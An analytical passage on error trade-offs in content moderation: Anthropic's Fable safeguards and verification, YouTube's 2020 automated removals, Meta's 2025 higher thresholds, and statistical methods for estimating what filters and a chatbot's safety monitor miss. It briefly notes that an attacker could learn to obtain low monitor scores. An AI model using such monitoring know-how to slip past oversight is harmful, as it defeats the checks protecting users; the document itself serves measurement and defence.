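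Elsewhere in its announcement, Anthropic describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, which is a different quantity. Suppose 30 of every 100 earlier interventions were on source code searches that the old rules meant to block. Allowing those searches would remove 30 interventions without making the classifier more accurate. To reach 60, the new classifier would have to remove another 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%. If the 60% is measured against the July classifier, which flagged more harmless coding than the one before it, some of the improvement only reversed that increase.

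Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more often. Even so, customers had a reason to welcome the reduction, and false alarms can drive them away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

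Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the same approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to verification programmes that offer adjusted safeguards.

Verification supplies information that the text of a request may not contain. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same words, so no threshold on the text alone can separate them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unverified people who ask about a subject intends harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 verified people, and the wording of a request multiplies the odds of harmful intent by ten. The chance of harmful intent is then about 1% for an unverified user and 0.01% for a verified one. An operator who acts above 0.1% should reroute the unverified user's request and let Fable answer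 the verified user's.

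## YouTube in 2020 and Meta from 2025: removing more, then less

Large platforms face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but over billions of posts and videos. In 2020 YouTube accepted more false alarms to miss less. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began doing the opposite in January 2025. Both companies published figures from before and after the change, but the figures show less than they seem to.

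### Removal without reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags a suspicious video, and then a person decides whether it breaks the rules. In March 2020, the pandemic sent many of these reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's decision to let the software remove many videos that nobody had checked. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

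Moderation usually works as a cascade, in which software flags videos and human reviewers decide whether to remove them. In 2020 YouTube took away much of the human review. A threshold low enough for sending videos to a reviewer is too low for removing them automatically. According to YouTube, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Suppose the software flags 10 million videos and reviewers would clear 4 million of them. Without reviewers, removals rise from 6 million to 10 million, and the extra 4 million are all mistakes. YouTube did not publish its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether it also changed them.

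YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals of videos its systems flagged in these areas more than tripled, and they included innocent videos of dares and challenges. YouTube also made each mistake less harmful. A removal can bring a strike, a penalty against the whole channel, but YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident. Under the cost rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold.

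The number of removals in the table comes from Tubefilter (2020), and the numbers of appeals and reinstatements come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
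| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Most of the removals came under three policies. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) lists 3.8 million for child safety, 3.2 million for spam and 1.7 million for nudity.

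### What appeals reveal about mistakes

YouTube reversed half of the removals that people appealed, but only 1.4% of all removals, so the same decisions can look very inaccurate or very accurate depending on the denominator. The first figure probably overstates the share of mistakes, because people whose videos broke no rule have more reason to appeal. The second understates it, because most people never appeal, even when YouTube is wrong.

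Comparing the two quarters narrows the range a little. Let $m$ be the share of removals that are mistakes, $a$ the chance that someone appeals a mistaken removal, and $b$ the chance that someone appeals a correct one. If YouTube decides every appeal correctly, then

$$\frac{\text{appeals granted}}{\text{removals}} = m\,a, \qquad \frac{\text{appeals rejected}}{\text{removals}} = (1-m)\,b.$$

Each quarter gives two such equations. If $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, the four equations have four unknowns, and solving them gives a share of mistaken removals of 21% before the change and 45% after it. Mistaken removals would have risen from 1.3 million to 5.1 million, accounting for 3.8 million of the 5.3 million extra removals.

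But people had less reason to appeal once most automatic removals no longer brought a strike. If this made everyone a fifth less likely to appeal, the same counts imply that 7% of removals were wrong before and 18% after, and that only about 1.7 million of the extra removals were wrong. The share of mistakes more than doubles either way, but its size depends heavily on how appeal habits changed, which the counts don't measure. Having careful reviewers relabel a random sample of removed videos would have settled the question.

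The extra removals had no visible effect on the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, which was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020, according to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*. One likely reason is that many removed videos had almost no audience. Axios reports that 42% of removed videos had no views and another 24% had between one and ten. The removals may still have helped, because the share would also have stayed steady if they had offset a rise in harmful uploads.

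In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing more reviewers back. According to Tubefilter, he said machines could not be as precise as people, and that reviewers make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube now sends most videos its systems flag to a trained reviewer before acting on them.

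### Meta asks for more confidence

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would require its filters to have much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off, in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts (transcript in Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*).

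Meta changed several other things at the same time. Its filters would search only for illegal content and severe violations, and it would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It dropped some of its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, and began using language models to check some posts a second time before removing them. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The later figures reflect all of these changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds.

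Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision. In December 2024 Meta removed millions of items a day, and one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excludes Meta's action against large spam attacks.

Meta then audited its automated systems and kept those that made too many mistakes switched off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. Additional signals can reduce missed violations as well as mistaken removals, while a higher threshold or a second required approval lets more violations through.

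### Six quarters of results

The table shows figures from Meta's reports, starting with the last quarter before the change. Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content. Meta estimates it from labelled samples.

| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals in December | 0.06–0.07% | |
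| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% | more sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% | increased | the changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | steady, apart from a brief doubling of false positives | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
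| Q2 2026 | precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that the new approach let more harm through. Meta attributes the rise in violent content only to the changes it made to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to counter the increase, including better guidance for enforcement. The drop of about a fifth in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta credits to adjusted detection, also suggests that detection settings affect how much violent content people see.

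By the middle of 2026, reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook was about three times as high as at the end of 2024, but people may not have seen three times as much of it. The largest increase came by the third quarter of 2025, when better training for reviewers and new review procedures changed how they labelled the samples. If reviewers recognise more of the violations in a sample, reported prevalence rises even though the posts are the same. Meta didn't say how much of the increase came from labelling, so the figures from before and after the change can't be compared.

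Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in sharing in March 2025. The reported range rose by only one view in every 10,000, so this is weak evidence that the thresholds had any effect.

Meta also reports the two errors in different units. It counts mistakes in removed items and harm in views, and a single post may have no views or ten million. Even a reader who knew exactly how much worse a miss was than a mistaken removal could not tell from these figures whether the change was worthwhile. The reader would also need the number of extra harmful views, the number of mistaken removals avoided, and a rough estimate of how many people would have seen the wrongly removed posts.

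### What precision covers

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contains the first global figures for precision. It also reports removals as a share of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of those items, and mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all items posted. Because nearly all content is harmless, the second figure is close to a false-positive rate. A false-positive rate below 0.1% sounds much better than a precision of about 90%, although both describe the same decisions.

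Meta still reports a large number of false positives. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives the company's figures for the quarter as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day combined.

To estimate precision, Meta draws a sample of removed items and labels them again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements, and that the measure covers most but not all removals. This is much better evidence than appeals, because the sample doesn't depend on who complains. But it contains only removed items, so it can't show violations that Meta failed to remove.

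A platform-wide precision average mostly reflects the category with the most enforcement actions. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items each quarter for spam but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam items with 92% precision and 8 million items for violence and incitement with 90% precision. Overall precision is 91.9%. If precision for violence and incitement falls to 60%, overall precision falls only to 91.2%. People who post news or political arguments could therefore face far more mistaken removals while the overall figure barely changes.

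Meta avoids this problem when it counts false positives. It measures precision for narrower groups of removals, multiplies each by the number of removals in that group, and adds the results. Publishing the separate precision figures beside the total would show users which policies produce the mistakes.

The spam removals also make it hard to compare 2025 with 2024. The December estimate of one to two mistakes in ten left out action against large spam attacks, while the later method includes spam. Even if the two figures covered the same removals, the share of mistakes would have gone from between 10% and 20% to roughly 10% on Facebook and at most 13% on Instagram, so it could have halved or stayed the same.

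### A brief doubling

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says a bug caused the number of false positives to rise by more than 100% for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. The report doesn't name the platform, country or policy area, or say how many days the rise lasted, so the cause could have been anything from a wrong threshold to a fault in the software that carries out removals.

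Counting removals would be a poor way to notice such a fault. Suppose 10 of every 100 removals are mistakes. If the mistakes double and correct removals stay the same, total removals rise 10%, from 100 to 110, which a busy news day could also cause. Precision falls from 90% to 82%, and labelling a sample of that week's removals would have a good chance of showing the drop.

A quarterly average can hide a short fault. If false positives doubled for one week, they would add about 4 million to a quarterly total of 53 million, based on the previous quarter's rate. This would affect up to 4 million people's posts but lower the quarter's precision by less than one percentage point. Operators who want to catch short faults have to sample and label every day or every week, at least in the areas where mistakes do the most damage.

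### Three ways to halve the mistakes

EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's mistakes in the US halved at about the time that its removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. Social Media Today objected that a platform that removes far less will make fewer mistakes whatever its accuracy.

The table shows how different the causes could be. In the first row, the platform removes 170 of 200 violating posts and mistakenly removes 30 harmless ones. In each of the other rows, it mistakenly removes only 15.

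| | Removals | Mistakes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 30 | 85% | 85% |
| Half of all enforcement switched off | 100 | 15 | 85% | 43% |
| Higher threshold | 140 | 15 | 89% | 63% |
| Better scores | 185 | 15 | 92% | 85% |

Meta's publication of precision in late 2025 was useful because precision distinguishes the first method from the other two. It distinguishes a higher threshold from better scores much less reliably. When a platform raises a threshold, it gives up the least certain removals first, so the precision of the remaining removals usually improves while recall falls. As with Anthropic's biology classifier, the two changes can be distinguished only with an estimate of misses.

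In the row with the higher threshold, the platform makes 60 fewer removals, 15 of them mistaken and 45 correct, so it avoids one mistake for every three additional violations it leaves up. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile if wrongly removing a post is more than three times as bad as leaving a violating one up. Many people would accept that ratio for a rude comment, but few would for a threat of violence. Meta followed the same reasoning when it decided to keep its filters on severe violations and wait for reports before acting on lesser ones.

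The US figures don't establish which row is closest to what Meta did. If US mistakes fell by 75% and US removals fell by half, then the share of removals that were mistakes also fell by half, and accuracy improved. But EMARKETER's figure for removals isn't specific to the United States, and Meta gave the 75% as a weekly comparison without the weekly counts.

Instagram provides the best evidence of a real improvement. Its precision rose from just above 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by the middle of 2026. Facebook's change, from above 90% to about 91%, is too small to mean much. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that prevalence held steady in most areas on both platforms over the same period, though violent content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% of views to 0.14–0.15%. Steady prevalence and higher precision together suggest that the scores improved,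 provided that violations didn't become rarer and people reported them as often as before.

Prevalence can also stay level when a platform removes much less, as it did when YouTube removed much more. If almost nobody would have seen most of the posts the platform stopped removing, leaving them up would hardly change the share of views that go to violating posts. Steady prevalence is therefore fair evidence that most users' feeds did not get much worse, but poor evidence about recall on individual posts. It can also hide harm to small groups, because an insult that one classmate reads adds only one view out of billions, however much it hurts the person it targets.

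### Counting violations under new rules

Meta narrowed its definition of a violation in the same month that it raised its thresholds. A post about immigration or gender that broke the old rules may be allowed under the new ones. If so, leaving it up no longer counts as a miss, so the measured prevalence of violations can fall even if users see the same posts.

Suppose that 0.10% of views went to hateful posts under the old rules, with 0.06% going to posts that are still banned and 0.04% to posts that Meta now allows. After the change, views of banned posts rise to 0.09% and those of newly allowed posts to 0.08%. Reported prevalence drops from 0.10% to 0.09%, but measured by the old rules it would have risen to 0.17%.

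When its rules change, a company can separate the two effects by labelling the same sample under both the old and the new rules. It can then report the old and new series side by side for a few quarters. None of Meta's quarterly summaries contains such a comparison.

Figures for violent and graphic content are much more informative than the stable figures for hateful conduct, because the rules that Zuckerberg announced he was dropping were about topics like immigration and gender. Meta also admitted that its efforts to reduce mistakes had raised the prevalence of violent and graphic content.

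New rules can also make an unchanged threshold unsuitable. A classifier trained under the old rules still gives high scores to posts that the company now allows, so removing those posts is now a mistake. The false-positive rate rises even though the scores and traffic are the same as before. The company has to take the sample it used to set the threshold, relabel it under the new rules, and choose the threshold again, even if it plans to be just as strict as before.

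In March 2026, Meta announced another change to its measurement: AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next report onwards. In that report, Meta says nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% because language models found violations that earlier systems had missed. This may well be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, they may overlook the same violations, which would make the measured drop larger than the real one. People would need to label part of the sample independently to rule this out.

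### Critics on both sides

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had long complained about Meta's mistaken removals, welcomed the company's admission that automated flagging had caused all sorts of mistakes. EFF (2025) cited reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not just to contested topics in US politics. Meta's progress reports for the first half of 2025 covered mistakes only in the United States, so they can't be used to check whether it did.

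In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for announcing the new approach hastily and without publishing any prior assessment of the effects on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automatic detection would have uneven consequences around the world, especially in countries in crisis. A global average can't show these differences, because a country with 1% of all views barely affects it.

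The Oversight Board also continues to find harmful posts that Meta chose to leave up. Its decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) overturned Meta's choice to leave a deepfake of a local politician on Facebook, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Such a case can show that Meta applied a rule wrongly, but we can't estimate how often that happens from a handful of selected cases.

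Outside groups report much larger increases in abuse than Meta does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, as reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Meta never lists hateful conduct among the areas where prevalence rose in its summaries from the same period. Both could be correct, because comments are only part of what people view on Facebook, and Meta's new rules may allow some comments that are hateful in the ordinary sense of the word. Meta also rejects claims that its 2025 changes led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

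Social Media Today pointed to another series, in which Meta's own detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters relative to user reports, and concluded that users were seeing more violating content. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the figure alone. Meta had decided to wait for reports about lesser violations, so the share it found first would have fallen even if it eventually removed them all. The figure does show that Meta now relies more on users to find bullying, and they have usually seen the post by the time they report it.

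### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta has since handed many of the decisions that follow a flag to language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 the models had replaced people for about half of review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. It says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

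If these figures hold on live traffic, they differ from YouTube's experience in 2020, when replacing people with software led to more mistakes. The gain is modest, though, since a model with 13% fewer errors would wrongly remove 87 posts where people would wrongly remove 100. How the errors cluster may matter more. Thousands of reviewers have different blind spots, while a single model repeats the same mistake on every similar post and can do so within minutes.

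Mistakes of this kind are especially harmful during elections. Wallace describes several from the autumn of 2026. The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that Meta had restricted the reach of some posts, and his opponent's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action.

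Meta first attributed the No Kings suspension to an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation had been correct, this would have been a simple case of distribution shift. Supporters of a cause all post at once on the day of a protest, and a filter calibrated on ordinary days could easily flag that activity as a coordinated attack.

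One remedy is to restore human review where a mistake does the most harm. Meta described 17 measures to Brazil's electoral court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This second stage takes little work because it covers a tiny share of the traffic. It does not prevent the restriction, and two hours is longer than the No Kings suspension lasted.

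*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports warnings from Meta employees, first published by *The Guardian*, that the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can count only the cases it hears about, so some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report. Meta's precision of 91% to 92% doesn't refute the complaints, because it covers removed content rather than accounts, and people who lose an account can lose years of posts.

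### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this reporting compulsory. Article 15 requires platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. Meta moved its integrity reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026, partly to match this timing.

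The breakdown by language is valuable because a single average would hide poor performance in Maltese or Estonian behind good performance in English. But the Act itself does not define the error rate. A company with YouTube's figures for the second quarter of 2020 could report that it reversed 1.4% of its removals or that it reversed half of the removals people appealed. Neither figure is the share of removals that were wrong. A platform can also lower any of these rates by removing less, so an error rate for removals needs to be read with an estimate of how much violating content the platform missed.

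Britain has considered setting minimum standards of accuracy for technology that online services can be ordered to use. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, the technology must meet the minimum standards, which the government sets after taking Ofcom's advice. In its May 2026 advice, Ofcom preferred audits to mandatory independent testing.

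In an audit, an assessor examines how a developer built, tested and maintains its system. In an independent test, an outside body runs the system on its own data, so the developer can't pick flattering examples. However, an error rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another, as happened with the jailbreak detectors. An audit can also cover what happens after accreditation, such as whether anyone resets the threshold after an update. But it may rely on the developer's own measurements, so the assessor needs the power to label a fresh sample.

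Any minimum standard also has to reflect the amount of traffic. On a service that carries a billion harmless messages a day, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms.

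## How Meta and YouTube estimate what their filters miss

Meta estimates its mistaken removals by relabelling posts that it removed. This audit can't find the violations that its filters miss, because those are still on the site among billions of ordinary posts. To estimate what their filters miss, Meta and YouTube have people label random samples of what users see. Both companies use the labels to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate.

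### Why the companies count views

If post $j$ has $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 when it breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, compared this to measuring the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air people breathe. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* contrasts a violating video that stays up for over a day but gets 100 views with one that gets thousands in the few hours before its removal. Counting hours online would make the little-watched video look worse.

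Prevalence reflects delays as well as misses. Facebook lists four reasons why people see violating posts: it fails to detect the post, wrongly clears it, still has it queued for review, or detects it only after people have seen it. The last two are delays, so a platform can lower its prevalence by removing the same posts faster.

Prevalence isn't enough to calculate recall either, because nobody knows how many views the removed posts would have had. The filters prevented 90% of harmful views if the removed posts would have had nine times as many views as the violating posts people saw, but only half if they would have had the same number.

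Every violating view also counts equally, whether the content is a crude insult or a death threat. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines total impact as the number of violating views multiplied by the harm per view, and says harm is much harder to measure than views.

### How precise the published figures are

Facebook sends its samples to reviewers in different regions, because what counts as hate speech depends on language and culture. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) reports a hate speech prevalence of 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020, or 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views.

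YouTube's method is better documented because Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess it. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how a classifier scores each video and YouTube divides views into four groups by score. A fifth group holds views of videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. YouTube samples views at random within each group. Trained reviewers label the sampled videos, and YouTube weights each group's violation rate by its share of all views.

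Barnett illustrates the method with invented violation rates and a daily sample of 4,000 views.

| Group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

These sample sizes follow a standard rule that makes each group's sample proportional to $W\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $W$ is the group's share of all views and $p$ is its violation rate. YouTube updates the sizes daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests that 30 days might be better when rates are changing quickly.

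In the example, the overall rate is 0.20% and the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise. Using nine groups instead of five lowers the standard deviation only to 0.052.

Averaging over a 91-day quarter reduces the 95% margin of error to about 0.011 percentage points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported for the first quarter of 2021, when its estimated rate was 0.18%. Google (2022) reported a rate of 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2022, so sampling error can't explain the drop. Rule changes might affect the rate, though. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it will rise if YouTube bans new types of content. The rate excludes spam.

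The margins cover only random sampling error. Barnett thought labelling errors were unlikely to be common, but he didn't have YouTube's data and didn't evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Software can also introduce errors. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) describes a bug that put a small amount of irrelevant data into the prevalence samples, though fixing it made no significant difference. In another case, Meta first reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.05% to 0.06% of Facebook views in the third quarter of 2020, then revised the figure to about 0.07%, which is outside the original range.

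Outside groups can run similar audits if the harm is common. For its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), Science Feedback collected about 3.3 million posts in October 2025 on five topics, including health and migration, from six platforms in four European countries. Fact-checkers labelled 500 posts per platform and country, sampled in proportion to views. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, 25% of the posts on TikTok contained misinformation, with a 95% interval of 22.6% to 27.5%. The figure was 12% on YouTube and 1% on LinkedIn. YouTube's 12% isn't comparable to its much lower violative view rate, because Science Feedback looked only at topics that attract misinformation and counted false claims whether or not YouTube bans them.

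### Looking for ten misses in a million

A sample of two thousand posts per platform is enough to estimate the harmful share when one post in ten is harmful. Suppose instead that a chatbot's monitor lets through a million outputs a day, ten of them harmful, and reviewers can read 3,000. Most outputs have a single reader, so the team can count outputs instead of views.

A random daily sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs contains 0.03 misses on average, so reviewers find about one a month. If a share $q$ of unflagged outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in a day's sample would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 0.1%. Finding none in a day is therefore compatible with up to 1,000 misses. If the monitor also raises 90 true alarms a day, its recall could be 90% (with 10 misses) or 8% (with 1,000).

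The monitor's scores can help the team find misses, because many misses probably score just below the threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged outputs, 10,000 in all, contain eight of the ten misses. The team reads 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other 990,000. It now finds an average of 1.2 misses a day in the high-scoring group, forty times as many as before.

The share of misses in this sample is much too high, because the team looked where misses were common. To correct for this, it divides each find by the probability $\pi_i$ that output $i$ would enter the sample:

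$$\hat M = \sum_{i \text{ in sample}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A miss enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then adds $1/\pi_i$ to the estimate, so it adds $\pi_i \times 1/\pi_i = 1$ on average. The average of $\hat M$ is therefore the true number of misses, even if the scores are poor, as long as every output could be selected. In the high-scoring group, the probability is 1,500 in 10,000, so each miss found counts as 6.7 misses. In the low-scoring group, it is 1,500 in 990,000, so each miss found counts as 660.

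| Found in the high-scoring group | Found in the low-scoring group | Estimated misses that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 667 |

The estimate averages ten only because the sample includes a low-scoring miss about once in 330 days, which raises the estimate into the hundreds. Each miss contributes about $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ to the variance. This is 5.7 for a high-scoring miss and 659 for a low-scoring one, so the two low-scoring misses account for 97% of the variance. The sample finds forty times as many misses as a simple random sample would, but the estimate's standard deviation is only about a third lower, at 37 misses compared with 58.

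The rule that fits YouTube's sample sizes would assign about 500 reviews to the high-scoring group and 2,500 to the low-scoring one. This would lower the standard deviation to 31, but the reviewers would find only 0.4 misses a day. A team that wants examples for retraining should read more high-scoring outputs than a team that wants to estimate the total.

Splitting the sample equally also makes it harder to rule out a very bad monitor. If the team finds no misses in 1,500 low-scoring outputs, the miss rate there could still be as high as 0.2%, or about 2,000 misses a day, which is twice the limit from the simple random sample. Reading more outputs lowers this limit. After 30 days with no misses found in the low-scoring group, it falls to about 66 a day, so recall could still be as low as 55%. Skipping the low-scoring group would make the estimate look far more stable, but the team would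 never see outputs from an attacker who had learned to get low scores.

Pinterest samples on the same principle, but without fixed groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Precision probably improved by less, for the same reason as in the chatbot example. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare, and they keep the sampled items for people to check.

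When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it runs the audit with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, because the scores affect only how likely each item is to be sampled. A larger difference suggests a mistake in the weighting.

### Reporting a limit when there are no finds

Facebook had the same problem with some of its rules, where as few as 1 in 100,000 posts were violations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) explains that Facebook could label only about 1,000 posts a day for each group of rules. It pooled labels over time, but for no more than 30 days, because a longer period could hide a sharp rise in violations. For the rarest violations, it reported an upper limit that should exceed the true prevalence 97.5% of the time.

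Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate such limits, repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the estimate varies. It fails if the labelled items contain no violations, because the new samples can't contain any either. The upper limit is then zero, even though the unlabelled items may contain violations.

Torabi and colleagues divide the posts into $K$ score ranges and add $1/K$ of an imaginary violation and $1/K$ of an imaginary harmless post to each range's labels. The chatbot example has two ranges, so the low-scoring one gets half an imaginary miss, which counts as about 330 real misses. The method therefore tends to overstate prevalence when labels are scarce, which Torabi and colleagues prefer to understating it.

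In tests on simulated labels based on real score distributions, the method gave reliable limits with about 20,000 labels for a violation with a prevalence of 0.03%. For one with a prevalence of 0.26%, it needed 50,000 labels, and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The more common violation was harder to measure because its frequency varied much more with the score.

In their data, the violation rate among posts that remained on Facebook often fell at the very top of the score range, because the company had already removed most violations there. Searching only the highest scores can therefore overlook violations that the filter missed, so a team should check where its own misses lie before dividing up its reviews.

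### Correcting cheap labels with known error rates

Careful review is expensive, so a team may use an AI model or less experienced reviewers to label more items, and then correct for their mistakes. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, and the cheap labels have recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of items labelled harmful follows the same formula as a monitor's flag rate:

$$q = \theta r + (1-\theta) f.$$

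Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose 0.10% of views are harmful, and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The labeller labels 0.14% of views as harmful, and the formula gives the correct 0.10%. If the labeller then becomes slightly stricter and its false-positive rate rises to 0.08%, it labels 0.17% of views as harmful. With the old error rates, the formula now gives 0.13%, and the team would report that the share of harmful views had risen by a third when only the labelling had changed.

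Remeasuring the false-positive rate could fix this, but only with a huge number of labels. If careful reviewers check 10,000 harmless items and find that the cheap labeller got five wrong, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.14%.

The correction can't give a useful estimate for the chatbot with ten misses in a million outputs. An AI judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would label about 1,009 outputs harmful, nine of them correctly. If the team slightly overestimated the false-positive rate as 0.11%, the formula would give about −100 misses.

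Pinterest prefers not to apply the correction to its main figures. For over a year it has used AI models to label its daily samples, and it monitors their error rates separately. On test sets labelled by policy experts, the models' F1 score was within 0.5% of the human reviewers', and Dobi and colleagues report that costs fell by a factor of more than ten. But similar F1 scores on a test set don't guarantee an accurate prevalence estimate. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items could do well on a test set with many violations, but if the true prevalence were 0.1%, the estimate would be about 0.6%.

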